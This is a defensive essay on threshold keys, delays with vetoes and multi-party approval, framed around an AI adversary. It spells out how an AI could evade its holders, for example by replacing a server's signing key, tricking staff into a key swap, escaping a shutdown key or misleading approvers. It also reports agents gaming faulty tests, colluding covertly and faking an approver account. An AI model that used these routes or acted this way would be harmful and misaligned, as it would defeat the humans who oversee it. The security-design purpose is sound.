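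Secure chips can leak secrets because calculating with a key slightly changes a chip's timing, power use and electromagnetic radiation. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed that this radiation could reveal private keys in the YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in. The flaw was in code from the chipmaker Infineon and had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security certifications. Yubico, which makes the device, had already switched to different code in new models, but owners can't update old ones. The attack requires having the device in a laboratory, so an AI would need human or robotic help with each holder's device.

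The secret is probably most exposed when the holders use it. Suppose three directors combine their shares every January to open an encrypted archive. An AI that runs the company's computers could wait until then and copy the key as the machine assembles it. Threshold decryption would keep the key in pieces, but the AI could still read the decrypted archive on the directors' screens. It wouldn't have to deceive or threaten anyone, because the directors would be opening the archive for their own reasons.

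### When nobody honours the key

A key for signing or approving something works only while other people and machines accept it. In March 1999, version 4.51 of the Netscape web browser trusted websites that a Canadian company vouched for with a 512-bit RSA key. *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026) describes factoring that key on a desktop computer. Anyone who had done this in 1999 could have impersonated almost any secure website to users of that browser. Netscape stopped trusting the key in 2002, so it is now only of historical interest.

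People can also stop honouring a key that nobody has broken. In 2016, a thief exploited a faulty smart contract on Ethereum and took about 3.6 million ether. Most of the network's users then adopted new software that moved the money to a refund contract without the thief's signature. The thief's key was still mathematically valid, but most of the network no longer accepted it as proof of a claim to the money. A minority kept the old rules, under which the thief still owned the ether, and their network survives as Ethereum Classic.

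An AI could try something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose a company's servers run only software signed with a key that is split among five directors. An AI that administers the servers might swap the public key they use to check signatures for one of its own, and could then sign any software it liked. The directors would still hold their shares, but the servers would no longer accept their key. If the AI couldn't change the servers itself, it could tell the staff who maintain them that the old key was unsafe and supply a new one. The December warnings make such a message more believable, since many organisations now have good reason to replace their keys quickly.

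If keys are easy to replace, a system can recover when the mathematics behind them fails, but whoever can replace a key can also install a hostile one. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that a quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards was far from practical, but still recommended designing systems so that people can replace a scheme quickly. Equipment with a permanent key avoids the risk of a hostile replacement but can't be repaired if the mathematics fails. The NSA warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026).

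A server that accepts a new key will run new software, but an encrypted file remains unreadable without the original key, whoever controls the computer that stores it. To get around the holders, an attacker needs another copy of the contents or a way to recreate them. An AI might rediscover a chemical formula in a laboratory, but it may have no way to recreate the only record of a private conversation.

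An AI may also have another way to reach its goal. If its developer has a shutdown key, the AI could copy itself to computers that don't respond to that key. An AI that wants money can look for a less well-guarded account, or earn it.

### Which secrets make an AI depend on people?

An AI would need people for their secrets only for a narrow class of secrets. The key must be random, and the encryption must have no flaw that the AI can find. The key must protect something the AI wants and can't recreate or find elsewhere. The holders must also avoid using the key where the AI can watch. An encrypted archive of unique records could meet these conditions if nobody opened it. Passwords and private facts aren't random, and most signing keys are vulnerable because someone controls the machines that recognise them.

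A shutdown key fails for a different reason. The AI's aim is to stop anyone from using it, so the key gives the AI a motive to get rid of the holders rather than look after them.

A system that stops unless the holders keep renewing its permission reverses that motive, because the AI then needs enough of them to stay alive and willing to renew it. But if the AI can alter the mechanism that checks the renewals, or run somewhere without it, it no longer needs the holders.

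Even when an AI needs a secret, it needs very little from the people who hold it. If the shares are on cards, it needs only the cards. If the holders have memorised their shares, a 3-of-5 rule means it needs three of them alive and able to speak, but not free or well treated. Once it has rebuilt an encryption key, it no longer needs the holders. Threshold signatures give holders more lasting leverage because they have to take part each time, though an AI that could force them to sign once might be able to do so repeatedly.

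The secret also doesn't protect people who don't hold it. Five people with shares of a valuable key could demand that the AI treat everyone else well in return for their help. But they would be bargaining for billions of people with a single asset, and an AI that found their demands too great could give up whatever the key unlocks. By contrast, an AI that needed people to run power stations, mines and factories would depend on millions of them every day. That dependence would last until machines could do the work, whereas dependence on a key can end the first time someone uses it.

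## Which arrangements hold up best when one adversary can reach every holder?

An adversary who can reach every holder will use whichever of the five routes works, so a defence against bribes helps little if forged requests still succeed. The table shows whether eight safeguards help against each route, and why. A quorum is any group of holders large enough to meet the threshold.

| Safeguard | Threat | Payment | Deception about what is being approved | Impersonation | Persuasion |
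|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Partly: more people to threaten, though one hostage may sway them all | Partly: more bribes, and more people who might report one | Barely: one false screen can fool every signer | Barely: one fake executive can call everyone | Barely: one argument can convince everyone |
| Separate organisations and countries | Yes: one gang, court or employer rarely reaches a quorum | Partly: the colluders are strangers, but each still has a price | Partly: only if each organisation checks for itself | Yes: the holders have no common boss to imitate | Partly: holders have different interests and advisers |
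| Different devices and software | No: a threatened holder uses any device correctly | No: so does a bribed holder | Yes: the attacker must falsify several displays | No: every device accurately shows the impostor's request | No: the holder understands the request and agrees |
| Meeting in person | Partly: holders can compare threats, but a distant hostage still works | Barely: a bribed holder can attend and keep quiet | Partly: holders can question the request, but may share one screen | Yes: a cloned voice can't enter the room | Partly: a sceptic can answer the argument |
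| Separate-channel check | No: a threatened holder approves anyway | No: a bribed holder skips the check | Partly: only if both people compare the exact data | Yes: the real person can deny the request | No: the request is genuine |
| Delay with a right of veto | Yes: the gang must stay hidden for the whole delay | Yes: people who took no bribe can object | Yes, if the people with a veto use other sources | Yes: the real person has time to find out | Partly: someone may remain unconvinced |
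| Limits on what a quorum may do | Yes: holders can't obey a forbidden demand | Yes: holders can't sell a power they lack | Yes: the system rejects the action, whatever the screen showed | Yes: it rejects the action, whoever asked | Yes: it rejects the action, however sincere the holders are |
| No holder | Yes: there is nobody to threaten | Yes: there is nobody to bribe | Yes: there is nobody to deceive | Yes: there is nobody to call | Yes: there is nobody to convince |

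Limits and arrangements with no holder help against all five routes because they don't depend on anyone's judgement. For the same reason, they suit only decisions that designers can make in advance, such as Apple's decision to destroy its administrator cards. The table omits penalties for collusion because they mostly raise the price of a bribe, and anonymous committees because they suit computers better than directors.

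For decisions that need human judgement, a delay with a right of veto is probably the best single addition, especially alongside limits on routine actions.

### Checking through a separate channel

A separate-channel check means confirming a request by a route the requester did not choose or supply. The Arup employee's call to head office was a check of this kind, but it came after the money had gone. A careful check has four steps:

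1. The holder ends the call or closes the message, and doesn't use any number or link from it.
2. The holder contacts the supposed requester using details that the two exchanged earlier, ideally in person.
3. The holder asks the requester to describe the request. A busy colleague might say yes to "Did you send me something to approve?" while thinking of a different payment.
4. The holder compares the answer with what the signing device shows.

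Secret code words only partly protect a holder who calls a colleague and reaches an AI imitating the colleague's voice. When the holder asks for the day's word, the AI could phone the real colleague, pose as the holder, ask for the same word and repeat it to the holder.

A code that depends on the request blocks this relay. Suppose a holder and a colleague meet and store the same two secret numbers, 5 and 3, in their offline pocket devices. To confirm request 7, the colleague's device computes 5 · 7 + 3, which is 4 modulo 17, and the colleague reads out 4. If the AI passes off that 4 as confirmation of request 8, the holder's device computes 5 · 8 + 3, which is 9 modulo 17, and rejects the 4. An AI that has heard the 4 but doesn't know the secret numbers has a 1 in 17 chance of guessing the right code for request 8, however much computing power it has. Real codes would use far larger numbers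 and a new pair of secret numbers for every request.

The code proves that someone used the colleague's device to confirm that exact request, but an adversary may have coerced the colleague or deceived them too.

### Delay and veto

A compulsory delay helps only if someone looks at the request before time runs out. A right of veto makes this the job of particular people, called watchers here, who can stop a request but can't approve one. It works as follows:

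1. A quorum approves a request. The system publishes the full request but doesn't act on it yet.
2. A clock starts, and the system alerts every watcher.
3. Each watcher checks the request against information that didn't come from the requester or the approvers.
4. Any watcher who objects sends a signed veto, which cancels the request.
5. If the clock runs out without a veto, the system carries out the request.

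The attacker now has to win over k approvers without any watcher raising an alarm. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of winning over each of five approvers, and each of three watchers has a 30% chance of missing a false request. If all these chances are independent, the watchers cut the attacker's chance under a 3-of-5 rule from 0.86% to 0.023%, or about 1 in 4,300. But watchers can fail together. If there is also a 10% chance that something silences all three, such as a fault in the alert system, the attacker's chance is about 0.11%.

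An AI that runs the network could block the alerts or the vetoes. The clock should therefore run only while watchers keep sending signed messages to confirm that they can see the request. Cutting off the watchers then stops the request instead of letting it through. But a watcher who falls ill or loses their internet connection also stops legitimate requests.

An attacker may try to hold up vetoes until the delay ends. On a blockchain, the attacker can pay to keep objections out for a while. Shamis and colleagues cite work by Berger, Felten and colleagues, who calculated how long the objection period must be for the defenders to win, given how many moves the dispute takes and how much each side can spend. For human watchers, weekends and holidays probably matter more, since a 24-hour delay that starts on Christmas Eve may give them no working time.

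In an emergency, the delay can help the attacker. If a company discovers that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its software, a seven-day delay gives them another week to do so. Designers can reduce this problem by setting the delay for each action according to its risk. Pausing payments or cancelling a stolen card can take effect at once, while adding a new administrator has to wait. Most AI systems should likewise allow a quick shutdown but require a delay before restarting.

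Vetoes also create a new way to block legitimate requests. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of winning over each of three watchers, it has a 27% chance of getting at least one to veto a legitimate request. Requiring two vetoes lowers that to 2.8%, but then a false request gets through whenever at least two of the three watchers miss it. If each has an independent 30% chance of missing it, that happens 22% of the time, compared with 2.7% when one veto is enough.

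One compromise lets a single watcher suspend a request for a few days, during which all the watchers must meet. After that, two watchers are needed to cancel the request. A lone watcher who has spotted a forgery has time to convince a colleague, and a lone obstructor can cause only a short delay.

### Dependence that nobody notices

Holders who were independent when an organisation chose them may not stay independent. Suppose nine people at three companies hold shares of a key. Over two years, two of the companies merge, all nine holders move to the same chat service, and a supplier replaces all their signing devices with the same model. Each change is sensible and breaks no rule. The threshold is still 5-of-9, but an attacker who gets into the chat service can now tell all nine holders the same false story.

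Shared dependence on an AI assistant is particularly easy to overlook, because each holder consults it alone. Suppose each holder asks an assistant whether a request looks safe, and the assistant wrongly calls a false request safe 5% of the time. Holders approve 90% of the time when told a request is safe, and always refuse when warned. If nine holders used assistants that made independent mistakes, the chance of at least five approving a false request would be about 1 in 50,000. If they all used the same assistant and got the same answer, the chance would be about 5%.

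The 5% figure is for honest mistakes. If the assistant were the adversary, it could call its own request safe every time. It could also summarise the request differently for each holder, then hide the differences if two of them asked it to help compare their summaries. Buying assistants from different companies may not help, since their products can run on the same model.

An organisation can find such dependences by listing what each holder relies on, such as an employer, country, device maker, phone company, chat service, AI model, or whoever replaces a lost device. An attacker could force an action through anything that at least k holders share, or block one through anything that at least n − k + 1 share. The list needs regular updates. It also helps to run a drill in which the organisation switches off the usual chat service for a day to check whether the holders can reach one another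 through a separate channel.

### Do AI agents count as separate approvers?

AI agents can influence one another, so replacing some human approvers with them may not make approvals independent, even though an agent has no family to threaten and no use for a bribe. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test. Code could pass only by gaming the test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

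Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the team agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If five approvers each had an independent 7% chance of wrongly approving a request, at least three would do so about 0.3% of the time. If they instead decided one after another, and each one's chance rose to 94% once an earlier approver had wrongly approved, at least three would do so about 19% of the time. The 3-of-5 rule would then be worse than a single approver, who would be wrong 7% of the time.

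This calculation probably overstates the danger. The experiments were about writing code, and the record that agents saw contained a method for beating the test as well as signs that they could get away with it. Approvers only have to make a decision, so they would not need to learn a method from the record. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

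In one experiment, an AI reviewer that didn't have to produce the work itself did much better, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record went on to cheat. Rejecting a cheat therefore blocks it but may not stop agents that see it from cheating too.

Vaid's results suggest that AI approvers should decide before seeing anyone else's vote, because an accepted example of cheating strongly influenced agents. They also suggest that warnings should come early. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted or rejected, but 82% cheated when it was already marked as accepted. The results also suggest sending each request to a fresh copy of the approver. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.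 The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only written notes.

AI agents may be more useful as watchers than as approvers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents were solving 71 mathematics problems when one found a flaw in the grading software. The trick spread through their shared library within 27 minutes. About 9% of the agents exploited the flaw and another 5% joined in after hesitating, but 24% refused and raised the alarm. If each of five AI watchers had an independent 24% chance of objecting, at least one would object about 75% of the time, although the objectors would usually lose a majority vote.

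If the holders are copies of one AI model, they are unlikely to fail independently. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misaligned behaviour may be correlated across copies, and that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one is safe alone. Agents may also find ways to communicate that their operators didn't intend. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently found one another through a secret message board. A cautious designer would therefore count all copies of a model as one holder, and would not count them at all when the request comes from the same model.

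An AI can also invent an approver. In July 2026, an agent being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program. The software developer Willison quotes the institute's finding that the agent also created a second account to pose as another person and endorse the change. The attempt failed. A system that counts approvals should accept them only from keys it has already registered, because anyone can open a new account.

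### Secure hardware from several makers

Another option is to give the shares to machines that follow a fixed program. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program on data the computer's owner can't read. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such environments to let an inventor show an idea to an investor without the risk of theft. AI agents for both sides would examine the idea and negotiate inside the environment, which would delete everything if they didn't reach a deal.

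Attackers sometimes break into these environments, so Stephenson and colleagues would split the secret among several, each from a different provider, under a k-of-n threshold. Suppose that at any given time an attacker has a 5% chance of knowing an unrepaired flaw in each maker's hardware. With five unrelated makers and a 3-of-5 threshold, the attacker has about a 0.12% chance of having usable flaws in at least three. If all five machines came from one maker, the chance would be 5%.

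Shamis and colleagues make a similar point about diversity: an attacker needs flaws in different makes of machine to be unrepaired at the same time. For a stored secret, this is true only if the machines refresh their shares between one flaw and the next. Different brands can also contain the same components. The YubiKey, for example, used code from Infineon.

The companies that run the machines could also collude. In Shamis and colleagues' model, colluders reach the threshold by recruiting the members with the least to lose, so two respectable companies don't strengthen a 3-of-5 rule if the other three are weak.

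Machines can't take bribes or feel sorry for a hostage, but an attacker can threaten, bribe or deceive the person who writes their program and can usually update it. If one team can update all five machines, the 3-of-5 rule depends on that team.

### Who must approve access to an AI's weights?

AI companies already use multi-person approval to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

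In a 2024 report, RAND, a US research organisation, warned about emergency routes around such controls. Experts told RAND that some staff, such as lawyers or system administrators, may have "break glass" access to all the relevant encryption keys. RAND also noted that systems that normally require several people to authorise access often have another route for urgent cases. An attacker who can fake an emergency needs to deceive only the people who control that route.

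Anthropic described its two-person rule in a May 2025 security report. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically, unlike Drift's approvals.

The rule is mainly a defence against the takeover of one person's account. Anthropic listed coercion of employees among the attacks it considered, but excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it aimed to stop. It defines them as people who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and this includes the employees whose requests the rule controls. The requester and the approver also share an employer, and probably a chat service, so a convincing false story could reach both.

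Anthropic's two-party approval rule was still in place in 2026. The company's February risk report, which withheld some details for public safety, extends the rule to other sensitive resources but still excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that the next report listed two-party approval among ten controls and redacted caveats about six of them, without identifying the six.

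Other developers publish less detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "multi-party approval" among its protections for unreleased weights. For models that have substantially accelerated AI development, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level that may include measures to "prevent unilateral access", but it doesn't specify a two-person rule. Google says its security measures also protect against a model stealing its own weights.

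If the model is the suspected thief, its role in approving changes matters. In 2025, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, in repositories that included security infrastructure. This saves time, but if Claude also wrote the change, its review adds much less than a second person's would. Anthropic required extra reviews for some changes.

### Redesigning a 3-of-5 key

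In the earlier example, a company's servers run only software signed with a key split among five directors. The company decides to replace that arrangement with a 5-of-9 threshold and a seven-day delay. The company, an auditing firm and a university, all in different countries, each appoint three holders and one watcher. Any watcher can veto a signed update. The holders use threshold signatures.

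The company has to create a new key and make its servers reject the old one, because the directors may have kept their old shares.

The delay also needs separate enforcement. Five holders can produce a valid signature in minutes, and the update is delayed only because the servers reject it until the waiting period ends. An AI that administers the servers could remove that check, so the check has to run on a device that the administrators can't change.

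| Attack | 3-of-5 in one company | 5-of-9 in three organisations, with a seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Coerce three colleagues, perhaps with one hostage | Coerce five people in at least two countries and keep every watcher silent for a week |
| Payment | Bribe three colleagues | Bribe five people in at least two organisations, and bribe or evade three watchers |
| Deception about what is being approved | Alter the company's signing software | Alter the software of at least two organisations, and fool or silence three watchers |
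| Impersonation | Imitate one chief executive | Imitate people whom holders in at least two organisations trust, and avoid exposure for a week |
| Persuasion | Convince three colleagues | Convince five people with different employers, and leave no watcher opposed |
| Theft of shares | Copy three shares | Copy five shares between two refreshes, then get past the watchers |
| Obstruction | Stop three holders | Stop five holders or win over one watcher |

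Three organisations each hold three of the nine shares, and signing takes five. No organisation can sign alone, and none can block a signature by withdrawing, because the other two still hold six shares. But an attacker who controls two whole organisations also has six shares and can sign, so if each organisation tends to fail as a unit, the 5-of-9 rule is equivalent to a 2-of-3 rule among organisations.

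Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding with each holder, and that each organisation has a 2% chance of an event that exposes all its shares. The old arrangement fails 2.8% of the time. Without the delay, the new one fails 0.86% of the time, and in about three-quarters of those cases the attacker takes over one organisation and then wins over at least two holders elsewhere. With the delay, the attacker's chance falls to about 0.1% if each watcher misses 30% of false updates and a compromised organisation's watcher always stays silent.

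One overlooked shared dependence could undo most of this protection. If every holder and watcher uses the same AI assistant, and there is a 1% chance that it helps a false update get through, the attacker's overall chance of success rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

The new arrangement is less likely to lose the key. If each share has an independent 5% chance of being lost, the chance that too few remain falls from 0.12% to about 0.003%. But the organisations will have to replace nearly twice as many lost shares, and each replacement requires cooperation between them. If the university withdrew with its three shares, the chance of losing the key would rise to 3.3% until someone replaced them.

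The main drawback is delay. Three directors could approve an update in an afternoon, but every update now takes at least a week, even one that repairs a flaw an attacker is already using. The company could let any three holders stop the servers immediately, without letting them install anything. An attacker with a 10% chance of succeeding against each of the nine holders would then have a 5.3% chance of forcing an unnecessary stop. That may be acceptable for servers that can be down for a few hours, but probably not for servers that run a hospital.
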